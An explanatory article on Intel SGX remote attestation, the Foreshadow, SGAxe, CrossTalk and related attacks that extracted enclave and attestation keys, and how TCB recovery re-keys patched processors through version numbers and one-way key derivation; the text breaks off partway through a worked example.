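# Intel SGX TCB recovery: giving processors new keys after a security break, and what it offers for AI chips

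## What does a relying party trust when a processor vouches for itself?

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of many Intel processors, isolates part of a program from everything else on the computer. It also lets a remote party check cryptographically which program is running there and how well patched the processor is. Intel announced the first chips with SGX in September 2015. Researchers have repeatedly broken its protections since then, most famously with the Foreshadow attack of 2018. Intel has responded with a procedure it calls TCB recovery, which gives patched processors new keys and lets outsiders tell them from unpatched ones. Designers of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, would face the same problem if they wanted those chips to prove their state to outsiders after a security break.

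### Someone else's computer

Suppose a hospital wants to process confidential scans on rented servers. Whoever runs the servers controls the operating system, which can normally read the memory of every program on the machine. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, calls the general problem secure remote computation: running software on a computer that an untrusted party owns and maintains, with some assurance that this party can neither read the data nor tamper with the work. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, solves the problem for a limited family of computations, but the paper describes its overhead as impractical. SGX has less overhead, but it requires the hospital to trust the chip's manufacturer.

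The protected region of the program is called an enclave. In the hospital's case it would hold the code that decrypts the scans, analyses them and encrypts the results. The code that receives and files uploads can stay outside, because it only handles encrypted data. The processor prevents all other software, including the operating system, and devices on the system bus from accessing the enclave's memory. In a lecture on the design, Intel engineer Anati (2018) placed the security perimeter at the edge of the processor package. The enclave's data are unencrypted inside the package, and the hardware encrypts them as they leave for main memory.

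Unlike most computer security, which protects a machine's owner from outsiders, SGX protects an outsider's data from the owner. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues list the operating system, the hypervisor (which runs several operating systems on one machine) and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) as untrusted. The trusted parts are the processor, its microcode and a few special enclaves that Intel writes and signs. The untrusted software still loads the enclave, gives it memory and decides when it runs, so a hostile operator can always stop the enclave but, if SGX works, cannot see inside it.

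The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for that to hold. Van Schaik and colleagues include the processor, its microcode, Intel's own enclaves and the runtime library that developers build into theirs. Microcode, the most important part for what follows, is low-level code inside the processor that Intel uses to implement the more complicated instructions. It is invisible to programmers and mostly undocumented. Intel can change the microcode, but not the silicon, after the chip has left the factory.

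### One attestation from start to finish

The operating system loads an enclave from an ordinary file, so the operator can read everything the enclave contains at the start. SGX software therefore ships without secrets, as *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues) explains. The secrets have to come later, from outside, and whoever sends them needs attestation to know what will receive them.

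The processor starts by fingerprinting the enclave it will vouch for. While the operating system loads the enclave, the processor logs the contents of each page of memory, its position and its security flags, and computes a SHA-256 hash of the log. This hash is the enclave's measurement, and any change to the code yields a different one. The processor also records a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave, usually its developer. This second hash stays the same from one version to the next.

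The hospital is now the relying party, which means it checks the attestation and decides whether to trust the machine.

1. The hospital's server sends a challenge that includes a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
2. The enclave makes a fresh key pair and hashes the public key together with its response to the challenge. It then invokes a processor instruction, EREPORT, which produces a report: the measurement, the signer's hash, the patch level of the hardware and the hash the enclave has just made. The processor adds an authentication code, a kind of checksum that takes a secret key to compute. Only one other enclave on the same chip can obtain that key.
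3. That other enclave is Intel's Quoting Enclave. It fetches the key with a second instruction, EGETKEY, and recomputes the checksum. A match establishes that the report came from a real enclave on the same processor.
4. A checksum of this kind is useless to the hospital, which does not have the key. The Quoting Enclave therefore replaces it with a digital signature made with its attestation key. The signed message is the quote.
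5. The hospital checks the signature, the certificates behind it and whether anyone has revoked them. It checks that the hash in the quote covers its own random number and the enclave's public key. Then it compares the measurement with the one it expects and looks at the patch level.
6. If all is well, the hospital encrypts its secret, say the key to the scans, to the enclave's public key and sends it. The operator's software carries every one of these messages and can read the quote, but it cannot read the secret.

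An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so to keep the secret it must seal it, which means encrypting it under a key that only this processor can derive and storing the result on an ordinary disk. The developer can tie the sealing key to the enclave's exact measurement, so that no other version can open the data, or to its signer, so that an updated version still can. Anati and colleagues expected many applications to attest rarely, perhaps only at enrolment, and to rely on stored keys afterwards. A relying party that works this way learns the state of the machine only when the enclave attests, and if someone later finds a flaw in the processor, the secret is already on the disk.

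Attestation also does not check the quality of the code. An enclave with a genuine quote can still leak data through a bug in its own code. In Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, documentation for a product that runs on SGX, a hypothetical user first audits the enclave's source code, then uses the quote only to confirm that the audited code is running.

Only keys that trace back to Intel distinguish a real enclave from a fake. Enclave code is regular software, as Anati pointed out in the 2018 lecture, and it will run in an emulator, a program that imitates an SGX processor and lets its operator see everything. The emulator can carry out all the steps above except the one that needs those keys. The relying party therefore accepts anything that can sign with the right key as genuine Intel hardware.

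### The two keys in the fuses

Those keys begin in the chip's fuses, a small memory that Intel writes once during manufacture and nobody can rewrite. Each processor has two secrets there, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021).

The root provisioning key lets the chip prove to Intel, and through Intel to everyone else, that it is a real SGX processor. Intel keeps a copy because it could not otherwise recognise the chip. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, which draws on older SGX documentation, that copy is stored in a hardware security module in a protected data centre. The root sealing key is used locally, mainly for sealing data and for the checksums that enclaves on the same chip use to recognise each other. Intel states that it generates this key at random, burns it into the fuses and then removes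 all traces of it from its own systems. Intel doesn't need a copy of this key, since it has no need to open its customers' sealed data, but nobody outside the company can verify the deletion.

Under DCAP (Data Center Attestation Primitives), Intel's current attestation scheme, an Intel enclave called the Provisioning Certification Enclave derives a signing key from the root provisioning key in the processor's fuses. The processor mixes the identity of the enclave's signer into the derivation, so an enclave that Intel did not sign would get a different, useless key. Intel computes the same signing key, called the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), from its own copy of the root key and publishes a certificate for the PCK's public half. On the machine, the Quoting Enclave generates an attestation key, the Provisioning Certification Enclave uses the PCK to sign a statement certifying that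 key, and the Quoting Enclave signs quotes with the attestation key.

The relying party follows the links back to Intel's root certificate, and each link adds something it must trust. It must trust that Intel protects its certificate-signing keys, that Intel's enclaves do not misuse the PCK, and that Intel's store of root provisioning keys stays secret. Anyone who stole a chip's key from that store could derive that chip's PCK without access to the machine.

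On servers with several processors, an enclave must get the same keys whichever chip it runs on, so the chips generate shared platform keys at random when the machine first starts up. According to Intel's documentation, each chip encrypts its copy under its own fuse-derived key, and the BIOS stores the results. Before the platform can get a PCK certificate, Intel's registration service must approve it by checking a signature from every chip, made with a key also derived from that chip's fuses. An operator can therefore wipe the platform keys and generate new ones, but trust in the new keys still depends on the same fuses.

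Intel's first attestation scheme, EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID), was designed to hide which processor had signed. Each processor belonged to a large group, and a verifier could tell only that some member of the group had produced the signature. The relying party sent each quote to an Intel service, which checked it and returned the result. DCAP uses ordinary ECDSA signatures and a certificate for each platform. The relying party can download the certificates in advance and check quotes itself, but the certificate makes the platform identifiable. Intel said that data-centre customers preferred more control and less reliance on its infrastructure. Its newer Xeon Scalable server processors never supported EPID, and Intel shut down the EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025.

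### Four parties

Intel has the widest control. It sets the root keys, writes the microcode and the special enclaves, issues certificates, and publishes the data that relying parties use to judge a machine's patch level. Intel does not normally have access to the machine.

SGX assumes a malicious operating system, so the usual way of delivering microcode updates, through the operating system, is not good enough. Van Schaik and colleagues describe how Intel instead passes new microcode to board makers, the companies that build motherboards and supply their BIOS. The board makers then ship the microcode inside BIOS updates. A bad BIOS update can damage a motherboard, so each maker has to test the update separately for each product.

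The operator decides whether to install that update and when to restart. It has physical control of the machine and carries all traffic between the enclave and the outside world. The operator may be a cloud company with good reason to keep its customers' trust, or a home user whose computer holds a film studio's keys that the user must not be able to read.

The relying party controls only its secrets and the rule for releasing them. It cannot patch the machine, only refuse to deal with it. Although it loses most from a flaw, it depends on someone else to install the fix, and that may be the party the system is meant to keep out.

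### New keys and cancelled keys

Suppose an attacker has used a flaw in the processor to copy a machine's signing key. Two possible remedies serve different purposes.

To revoke a key or certificate, an authority publishes that it is no longer to be trusted, and relying parties then reject anything signed with it. For DCAP, Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines the format of the lists that revoke PCK certificates. On multi-processor servers, Intel's registration service rejects a new platform if the certificate of any of its chips has been revoked. After revocation, a machine can still run enclaves, but it can no longer prove to anyone that it is running them.

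Re-keying gives the repaired machine a new key that it could not have computed while unpatched. Anati and colleagues intended this from the start. They wrote that if a microcode update changes the TCB, the attestation key should change too, so that a signature reflects the state of the processor that made it.

Neither revocation nor re-keying is enough alone. Revoking the old key without issuing a new one makes the thief's quotes fail, but also those of an honest owner who has installed the fix. Issuing a new key without acting against the old one gives the owner a good new identity, but the thief can go on signing with the old key, and a relying party that still accepts that key will hand over its secrets. Intel's EPID service returned GROUP_REVOKED when Intel had withdrawn trust from the keys, and GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE when the platform lacked a fix and could regain its standing by installing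 it and obtaining new keys.

Revoking a key takes only a published list, but replacing it is harder. A processor computes its PCK from a root key stored in fuses that no one can rewrite, and the same computation on the same root key always gives the same result. Erasing a stolen PCK from the machine doesn't help, because the chip would derive the same key again and the thief would still have a copy. Intel also can't send a new secret over the network and be sure who receives it, because the chip would have to identify itself with the key that leaked.

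## What did Foreshadow and later attacks take from SGX?

Intel faced this problem in 2018. On 3 January, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium told the company that they could read the memory of SGX enclaves from outside. A second team, from the Technion in Israel, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and the Australian research agency CSIRO, found the same flaw independently and reported it on 23 January, according to the two teams' website, *Foreshadow*. The attack became public under that name on 14 August. Intel calls the underlying flaw L1 Terminal Fault. Its security advisory of that day, *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018), lists three generations of Core processors and two families of Xeon E3 chips as affected. Low-power Atom processors with SGX were not affected.

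### Data the processor should have refused to read

A modern processor starts later steps of a program before earlier ones finish, based on a guess about what comes next. It discards the results if the guess was wrong or the program wasn't allowed to access the data, but some traces remain. The discarded work may have moved data into a cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and a program can work out what a cache holds by timing its reads. The Meltdown attack, published in January 2018, used such traces to let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory.

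SGX seemed immune to Meltdown. When outside software tries to read enclave memory, the processor returns a dummy value, so any instructions it runs ahead of time can use only that value. The conference slides for *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) quote a February 2018 news report that called enclaves "completely secure".

Some processors did not apply this protection while handling a failed address translation. Programs use addresses that the processor translates into physical memory locations, using tables that the operating system maintains. A translation fails if the table marks the address as absent. Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* (2018) explains that affected processors would still compute a location from the failed entry and look for its data in the level 1 (L1) data cache, the one closest to the core. If the data were there, the processor briefly computed with them,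 without applying the SGX check, before it raised the error. Enclave data in this cache are unencrypted.

The attack worked only if the attacker's code ran on the same physical core as the enclave and the data was in that small cache. An operator who controls the operating system can meet both conditions with little difficulty, because the operating system decides what runs where and can have enclave data loaded into the cache even while the enclave is idle. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, report that they could copy an enclave's entire memory at any time. An ordinary program, such as one belonging to another customer on the same cloud server, could carry out the basic version of the attack without controlling the operating system.

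Earlier attacks on SGX depended on a weakness in the victim's code, which its developer could fix. Foreshadow worked even against flawless code, so Intel's own enclaves were as exposed as any other, although specialists had written them to erase sensitive values as soon as possible.

### From a sealing key to a forged quote

The most valuable target was Intel's Quoting Enclave, which signs quotes. Under EPID, the attestation scheme of the time, each machine obtained its attestation key from Intel when its owner first set up SGX. The Quoting Enclave then sealed the key and stored it on the machine's disk in a file that could be decrypted only with the enclave's sealing key.

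The researchers used Foreshadow to read the sealing key from the Quoting Enclave's memory. They used this key to decrypt the file and obtain the attestation key. They could then sign quotes for any program they liked, and Intel's attestation service accepted the forgeries. The code attested by these quotes ran outside any enclave, as ordinary software under the researchers' full control.

In the hospital example, the operator of the rented server could now send a quote that carries the audited program's measurement and a valid signature. The quote would pass the hospital software's checks, and the software would use the public key in the quote to encrypt the key to the scans. The operator could decrypt the message, having created the public key and its matching private key outside SGX. As Van Bulck and colleagues explain, an attacker could also sit between a real enclave and its customer,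 reading and changing everything they exchange, or invent results of computations that never took place.

Foreshadow could only read memory, not change it, but the secrets it read protected everything else. With an enclave's sealing key, an attacker could open the enclave's stored data, alter it and seal it again, and the enclave could not detect the change. Van Bulck and colleagues called the SGX design brittle for this reason, and in their slides they advised designers of similar systems to avoid a single point of failure.

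### One stolen key and a whole group in doubt

EPID made the theft worse because its signatures hide which processor in a group made them. If a thief copies one chip's key into a thousand emulators, each emulator's quotes look like those of an honest machine. In EPID's fully anonymous mode, a relying party cannot even tell that the quotes all come from one key. Van Bulck and colleagues needed only a few machines of their own, but according to the abstract of their Foreshadow paper, the extracted keys affect millions of devices.

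Intel could revoke a key it knew was stolen, but it had little chance of detecting a theft. According to the *Foreshadow* website, the attack leaves no traces in typical log files, and an attacker who controls the machine can probably edit the logs anyway. The key of any unpatched processor might therefore have been stolen, and a relying party that received a quote from the group could not rule out that it was signed with a stolen key.

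EPID also had a linkable mode that let a relying party recognise when two quotes came from the same signer. An Intel spokeswoman recommended it in 2020, after a later attack, as a way to detect fraudulent use of stolen keys, according to *New exploits plunder crypto keys and more from Intel's ultrasecure SGX* (2020). Linkable signatures would expose a thousand emulators sharing one key, but not an operator who steals a single machine's key and uses it in that machine's place. DCAP uses a separate certificate for each platform, so a key known to have leaked casts doubt on only one machine. It does not help a relying party find out which machines' keys have been stolen without anyone noticing.

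### What Intel changed

The Foreshadow paper stressed that the attack exploited a "microarchitectural implementation bug" and did not undermine the design of SGX, in a passage quoted by Anjuna, a company that sells software for running programs in enclaves. Intel's response relied on this distinction, because Intel could correct the processor's behaviour with new microcode and keep the rest of the design.

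The microcode clears the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave, so no enclave data remain there for other software to read. Intel had already released this microcode under an earlier advisory, and van Schaik and colleagues date it to the second quarter of 2018, before the attack became public. Operating systems and hypervisors also needed changes to protect ordinary programs and virtual machines. SGX cannot rely on the operating system, which may be hostile, and Intel states that protecting enclaves requires no such changes.

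Clearing the cache on exit does not help while the enclave is still running. With hyper-threading, one physical core runs two streams of instructions at once, and both use the same L1 cache. An attacker running one stream can read the data of an enclave running in the other before the processor clears it. Intel's microcode update did not prevent this, but it made attestation report whether the BIOS had enabled hyper-threading, and Intel left relying parties to decide whether to accept such machines. Intel considers the flaw fully mitigated for SGX when hyper-threading is off. The update also made enclave keys depend on the setting, so an enclave that sealed data with hyper-threading off cannot unseal it with hyper-threading on. This stops an operator from passing attestation with hyper-threading off, then turning it on and attacking the sealed data as an enclave unseals it. *An Overview of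 Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) still recommends disabling simultaneous multithreading, the general name for the technique, as it has since its January 2023 edition.

The update also raised the security version number (SVN) of the processor's SGX implementation, the counter that records security fixes, which gave enclaves on the machine new sealing keys. The machine also needed a new attestation key, because someone else might have the old one. To get one, it had to go through provisioning again, proving its new patch level to Intel, receiving a new EPID key and sealing that key for the Quoting Enclave. Intel could then distinguish quotes made with the new keys from those made with the old ones.

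### Why the patch needed new keys

Suppose the operator of the hospital's server steals the attestation key on Monday and installs the new microcode on Tuesday. The processor now clears its cache, so the same theft would no longer work, but the operator already has the key in an ordinary file. On Wednesday, the operator can use that key in an emulator on any laptop to sign a quote, without involving the patched processor. If Intel had changed only how the processor handles its cache, the hospital would still accept the forged quote.

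An attacker who holds a stolen signing key can write any patch level into a quote, so relying parties have to judge the patch level from the key that signed it. Once patched processors sign with new keys, a quote signed with the stolen key can only pass as coming from an unpatched machine, which relying parties can refuse.

The new keys must also be inaccessible under the old microcode. Processors do not store microcode updates permanently and must reload them each time the computer starts, as van Schaik and colleagues note. An operator who controls the BIOS could otherwise install the update, obtain a new attestation key, restart with the old microcode and use Foreshadow to steal the new key. Intel therefore had to bind the keys to the version number, so that a processor running old microcode cannot compute the keys of the new version.

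Re-keying protects future secrets, but it can't undo earlier leaks. Someone who copied both a sealed file and its old sealing key can still open the file, and an attacker who read a secret from an enclave's memory still knows it. The hospital would have to re-encrypt its scans under a new key, which would not protect scans the operator has already decrypted. New keys would have been pointless without the cache fix, because an attacker could have stolen them in the same way.

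### Later breaks

Researchers kept finding new attacks on SGX, and Intel carried out more recoveries. The table covers attacks that can be launched from software. Its descriptions of the leaks mostly follow the survey by van Schaik and colleagues.

| Attack | Public since | What leaked | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plundervolt | December 2019 | RSA and AES keys, through calculation errors that the attacker caused | Microcode and BIOS updates that let the BIOS lock software control of the voltage |
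| Load Value Injection | March 2020 | Whatever an enclave's own code could be tricked into revealing | Updated Intel software, recompiled enclaves |
| CacheOut and SGAxe | January and June 2020 | Enclave memory, including keys that lead to the attestation key | Microcode, new attestation keys |
| CrossTalk | June 2020 | Random numbers and enclave keys, even from other cores | Microcode that locks the memory bus during certain instructions |
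| ÆPIC Leak | August 2022 | Enclave memory and registers, including keys | Microcode, software changes, hyper-threading off |
| MMIO Stale Data | 2022 | Random numbers and enclave keys in transit | Microcode, software changes, hyper-threading off |
| Downfall | August 2023 | Vector registers, which often hold AES keys | Microcode |

Not every attack extracted the attestation key. Plundervolt used a software control to lower the processor's voltage until the processor made mistakes. Comparing the faulty results with correct ones can reveal an encryption key. *Risk Analysis of Intel SGX and Other TEEs* notes that the researchers did not break remote attestation this way, but that a well-engineered version of the attack plausibly could have. Intel changed attestation to report whether the voltage control was locked, as it had done for hyper-threading.

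Load Value Injection reverses the usual attack by feeding false values to the enclave while the processor is working ahead, so that the enclave's own instructions expose its secrets. Only the enclave's developer can apply the remedy, which is to recompile it with extra instructions that make the processor wait. Intel updated its SGX software, worked with others on compiler options and announced a TCB recovery, according to advisory text reposted in *Protecting your Swift 5 from Intel SA 00334*. A recovery is a weaker remedy here than it was for Foreshadow. Intel's attestation data can show that a platform needs hardened enclaves, but Intel says it cannot show whether a particular enclave is hardened. The relying party has to tell that from the enclave's measurement, which identifies the exact build.

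SGAxe repeated the Foreshadow theft almost exactly. The Hacker News (2020) reported that researchers at the University of Michigan recovered the sealing keys of Intel's production Quoting Enclave, decrypted its stored data and obtained the machine's EPID attestation keys. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation service trusted it. So a machine could install the Foreshadow fix, receive new keys and have those stolen too. Intel's spokeswoman said the microcode fix would again lead to new attestation keys, in case the old ones had leaked. Intel replaced all the keys without trying to establish which had been stolen.

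CrossTalk, by researchers at VU Amsterdam, showed that an attacker does not have to share a core with the enclave. A buffer shared by all cores kept the results of certain instructions, including the output of the processor's random number generator. The ECDSA signature scheme needs a secret random number for every signature, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key. Running code on a different core from the enclave, the researchers extracted its complete ECDSA key. They had first shown Intel a leak from the buffer in September 2018, and the fix became public 21 months later. The Hacker News attributes the delay to the difficulty of implementing the fix.

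### The same kind of flaw in new places

All the attacks in the table except Plundervolt and Load Value Injection read enclave data that pass through or remain in parts of the processor that other software also uses. Van Schaik and colleagues call this a continuing trend. Foreshadow read the L1 cache. A 2019 flaw let the graphics unit on the same chip read the first 8 bytes of every cache line, the 64-byte block in which a cache stores data. Other attacks that year read internal buffers that carry data to and from the core, and the attacks of 2020 and 2022 read additional buffers.

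In 2019 Intel responded to the buffer attacks by overwriting the buffers whenever the processor switched between programs that should not see each other's data. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could get around this fix, because data pushed out of the L1 cache sometimes ends up in one of these buffers after the overwriting has finished. The attacker could therefore push out chosen data and read it from the buffer. Earlier researchers had noticed leakage of about 0.1 bytes per second despite the fix; CacheOut reached up to 2.85 kibibytes per second. It also worked on Whiskey Lake, a processor generation with hardware protection against both Foreshadow and the buffer attacks.

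In November 2019, Intel published microcode that allowed newer processors to switch off TSX, a feature that some variants of CacheOut needed. This helps a computer owner keep out malicious programs, but it doesn't protect an SGX enclave, which has to withstand a hostile operating system that can switch TSX back on.

Newer chips avoided the known leaks only for a time. In the survey's table of affected platforms, Rocket Lake, a generation from 2021, was immune to all five data leaks listed from 2018 to 2020. MMIO Stale Data, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall then affected it within about a year. ÆPIC Leak did not affect the older generations in the table. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the survey's companion website, says that this attack completely compromised enclave signing keys and that its source code was publicly available. Part of the pattern may come from researchers looking for new flaws close to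 where they found the last ones, but several of the leaks did expose the same keys.

The fixes also resemble each other. They stop other software from running alongside the enclave, clear the caches and buffers it has used, or make cores take turns with a shared buffer. According to the survey, Sanctum, an academic alternative to SGX, was designed from the start to clear and partition shared resources, but Intel did not do this proactively and had to issue microcode updates as researchers disclosed new attacks.

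Intel numbers its recoveries and had reached 21 by February 2026, according to its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. One recovery can cover several flaws, some far less serious than Foreshadow, so the total is not a count of stolen keys. Number 21 concerned only TDX, a newer Intel technology that protects whole virtual machines. But the list still includes leaks of leftover data from inside the processor. Recovery 17, in February 2024, covered one called Register File Data Sampling. Gemini Lake, a low-power Atom design that Foreshadow had not affected, was among the chips that needed new microcode for it.

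## How can a chip with fixed fuses get new keys?

Each recovery had to give new keys to processors that customers already owned, although nobody can rewrite the secrets in their fuses. SGX can do this because the processor never releases a fuse secret directly. When an enclave requests a key, the processor computes one from the fuse secrets and facts about the enclave and the machine. Changing any of those facts changes the key, and a recovery changes one of them, a version number.

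Version numbers are not secret, though, so an attacker can put a higher one into the computation as easily as Intel can. The new keys are safe only if someone who has broken the old version still cannot carry out the computation for the new one. SGX has two protections, which stop different attackers. The microcode rejects requests for keys above the current version, and a one-way function prevents older versions from obtaining the material for newer keys.

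### Two version numbers

The ISVSVN is the version number of an enclave's software. (ISV stands for independent software vendor, the enclave's developer.) The number is in the certificate that the developer signs for each enclave. The processor reads it from there when it starts the enclave, so an enclave cannot claim a version that its developer did not sign. The developer should raise the number only for a security fix. According to Intel's developer manual, several releases with new features can share one number if they are equally secure. The number is a 16-bit integer, so it has 65,536 possible values. That is plenty for security fixes, but a developer whose build system raised it with every build could run out.

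The CPUSVN is the 128-bit version number of the processor's side of the TCB. It reflects the microcode and the authenticated code modules, which are signed programs for tasks such as checking the BIOS at start-up. Each component has its own counter. Intel raises a component's counter when it fixes a security flaw there (Anati, 2016, *TEE*).

The CPUSVN packs these counters together. *Technique for supporting multiple secure enclaves* (Johnson, Savagaonkar and colleagues, 2015), an Intel patent on an early version of SGX, suggests a 64-bit register with eight 8-bit counters. The inventors filed it in December 2010, almost five years before the first SGX chips, so its details may differ from the product.

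A CPUSVN is a bundle of counters, so software cannot compare two of them as ordinary numbers. Suppose one machine has microcode at version 4 and a start-up module at version 2, and another has both at version 3. Neither machine is newer than the other. Intel lets software obtain keys for a CPUSVN it recorded earlier if every component is now at the same version or a higher one. To reopen its data after an update, an enclave needs the old CPUSVN, so it has to store that value alongside the data.

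### The inputs to a key

An enclave asks for a key with the EGETKEY instruction. It passes the processor a request that names the type of key and sets some of the inputs. According to Intel's manual entry *EGETKEY*, the processor assembles the inputs for that type of key, combines them with a value unique to the chip, and writes the resulting 128-bit key to the enclave's memory.

That entry does not name the function that combines them. In the patent it is AES-CMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short value that nobody can predict without the secret key. In simplified form, the derivation is:

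```
key = CMAC( B(v);  key type, CPUSVN, ISVSVN, product ID,
                   measurement, signer, attributes,
                   owner epoch, root sealing key, random value )
```

B(v) is the chip's base key for processor version v. The microcode computes it from the root provisioning key in the fuses, and it serves as the secret key for CMAC. Everything after the semicolon is the message. The owner epoch is a random value that the computer's firmware stores and that a new owner can replace. Each type of key uses only some of the inputs:

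| Input | Sealing key | Report key | Provisioning key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUSVN | Current or older, as requested | Current only | Current or older, as requested |
| ISVSVN | Current or older, as requested | Omitted | Current or older, as requested |
| Product ID | Included | Omitted | Included |
| Measurement | Optional | Included | Omitted |
| Signer's hash | Optional | Omitted | Included |
| Attributes | Those the enclave selects | All | Those the enclave selects |
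| Owner epoch | Included | Included | Omitted |
| Root sealing key | Included | Included | Omitted |
| Random value | As requested | As requested | Zero |

Sealing keys depend on both fuse secrets, so Intel cannot decrypt a customer's sealed data with only its copy of the root provisioning key. An enclave can obtain the sealing key of an older version so that it can still read its stored data after a security update.

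The report key protects messages between enclaves on the same chip, such as the report that the Quoting Enclave turns into a quote. The processor derives the key using the measurement of the enclave that will check the report, so no other enclave can obtain it. Reports are short-lived, so enclaves don't need report keys from earlier CPUSVNs. The processor always uses the current CPUSVN, and an update that raises it invalidates any report not yet checked.

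The provisioning key identifies the chip to Intel, which must be able to compute the same key. It is therefore derived without the values Intel doesn't know, namely the root sealing key, the owner epoch and any random value chosen on the machine. (Intel's summary table lists the random value as an input to this key, but Costan and Devadas show a zero in its place, which fits the key's purpose better.) The inputs include the signer's hash and the ISVSVN, so the key also changes when Intel fixes a flaw in its own provisioning enclave and raises that enclave's version. Intel restricts the key to enclaves whose attributes include a special permission.

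The attributes also record whether an enclave runs in debug mode, which lets outside software read its memory. The enclave cannot leave this flag out of the key derivation. A debug copy of an enclave therefore gets different keys from the real one, as Anati noted in the 2018 lecture, so nobody can use debug mode to read the real keys.

Later processors accept more inputs. Fortanix (2018), a company that builds software for SGX, describes a 64-byte configuration value with its own 2-byte version number, and additional product IDs.

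Changing the owner epoch also changes a chip's keys without touching the fuses. Intel included this feature so that someone who sells a computer can make the enclaves' old secrets inaccessible to the buyer. It would not work as a recovery procedure, because it makes all sealed data unreadable, including the honest owner's, and doesn't change the provisioning key, so the chip would look the same to Intel as before. In tutorial slides on SGX, Intel (2015) also assumed that hostile system software could set the owner epoch itself, so a new epoch is no evidence that anyone has installed a fix.

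### What the microcode refuses

Suppose version 1 of the hospital's enclave has a bug that leaks its keys. The developer fixes the bug and raises the ISVSVN to 2, and the new enclave seals the hospital's data under a version 2 key. The server's operator still has a copy of the old enclave, whose signature remains valid, and the processor will run it. The operator can make the old enclave leak every key it receives, so the processor must not give that enclave the version 2 key.

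EGETKEY prevents this with an access check. If the requested ISVSVN is higher than the enclave's own, the instruction returns an error code and no key. According to Intel's manual, an enclave also may not request a key for a CPUSVN beyond the processor's current one. Requests for the same or a lower version succeed, so version 2 of the enclave can still open what version 1 sealed.

The check guards against an attacker who has to ask the processor for keys. It is enough for flaws in an enclave, because an enclave never holds the base key. The enclave receives only the output of CMAC, and the output for version 1 does not help anyone compute the output for version 2. The microcode that does the check is also separate from the flawed enclave.

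The check would probably have been enough against Foreshadow too. An operator who reverted to the old microcode could again steal every key an enclave received, but that microcode would still compare version numbers correctly, so it would not deliver the new version's keys.

The check does not stop an attacker who obtains the base key or finds a microcode flaw that lets a request skip the comparison. If the base key were the same for every version, an attacker who had it could compute the key for any version on a laptop, without using EGETKEY.

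### What old microcode cannot compute

One-way derivation covers this case by giving each version its own base key. The rule in the patent by Johnson and colleagues, in simpler notation, is:

```
B(v − 1) = F( B(v) )
```

F is a one-way function, easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Johnson and colleagues recommend using AES for it. The microcode encrypts a fixed, public constant with B(v) as the key, and the result is B(v − 1). One encryption therefore turns a newer base key into the next older one. An attacker going the other way would have to find the 128-bit key that encrypts the known constant to the known result. Unless there is a better method than trying every key, that could take up to 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) attempts.

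Each older key comes from a newer one, so the chain must start with the newest key the chip will ever have. Intel must fix the highest possible version when it designs the chip, long before it writes the microcode for that version. When the machine starts, the microcode reads the secret from the fuses, locks them against further reading, and applies F once for every version between the maximum and its own. The patent recommends an initial maximum of 32. Version 3 of the microcode would then apply F 29 times, and version 4 would apply it 28 times. A security update gives the chip a new base key because the updated microcode applies F one time fewer.

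After start-up, the microcode keeps only the final result, in protected storage. If an attacker later reads B(3) from the running machine, the microcode has kept nothing else from which they could derive B(4).

An updated machine needs the older base keys to open old data. With the chain, the microcode stores one value and can compute all the older keys from it. A simpler design would compute each version's base key directly from the root key, so an attacker who stole one would learn nothing about the others. But the microcode would then have to store a base key for every past version or keep the root key accessible while the machine is running.

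In the patent, only the microcode's own version determines the length of the countdown. The version numbers of the other components in the CPUSVN enter in a later step, after the microcode has checked that none of the requested numbers exceeds the current one. The design relies on this check for the components that the microcode can supervise, and on the one-way function for the microcode itself, because nothing above the microcode can check it.

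The public evidence for the access check is stronger than for the chain. Intel's manual specifies the check, including its error codes, and Costan and Devadas explain that it stops an attacker from running an old, vulnerable enclave to read secrets that have moved to the new one. They describe the steps that produce the base key as largely undocumented. The details of the chain come from the patent and from Intel's 2015 slides, which date from three months before the first SGX chips. The slides show the same loop and state its purpose: "Calculate older keys from newer keys, but not reverse."

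In a 2016 talk, when SGX chips were already on sale, Anati confirmed that an updated machine can obtain older sealing keys, while one that hasn't been updated cannot obtain newer keys. Anati attributed this to a one-way function of the hardware's root key, so the chips Intel sold very likely work this way. None of these sources gives the exact function or the length of the chain in those chips.

### A worked example

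Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has a maximum version of 8, and its microcode is at version 3 when an attacker captures the base key B(3). This is a worse break than Foreshadow, which obtained individual enclaves' keys. Assume the attacker also learns the root sealing key.

| Version | Times the chip applies F to reach the base key | What an attacker with B(3) can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Compute it by applying F twice |
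| 2 | 6 | Compute it by applying F once |
| 3 | 5 | Use it directly |
| 4 | 4 | Nothing, without reversing F |
| 5 to 8 | 3 to 0 | Nothing, without reversing F several times |

For versions 1 to 3, the attacker can compute the sealing keys of every enclave on this chip and the chip's provisioning keys. The attacker knows the base keys and the root sealing key, and the other inputs to the formula are either public or available to whoever controls the machine.

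Intel fixes the flaw and raises the version to 4. When the machine next starts, the microcode applies F four times instead of five and stops at B(4). To compute B(4), the attacker would have to find the input that F turns into B(3). The stolen root sealing key does not help, even though it never changes, because the formula also needs B(4). If the operator restarts the machine with the version 3 microcode, the chip computes B(3) again, which the attacker already has.

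The hospital's enclave has a file on disk that it sealed at version 3. After the update, it can still open the file:

1. The enclave reads the CPUSVN that it stored with the file and asks EGETKEY for the sealing key of version 3.
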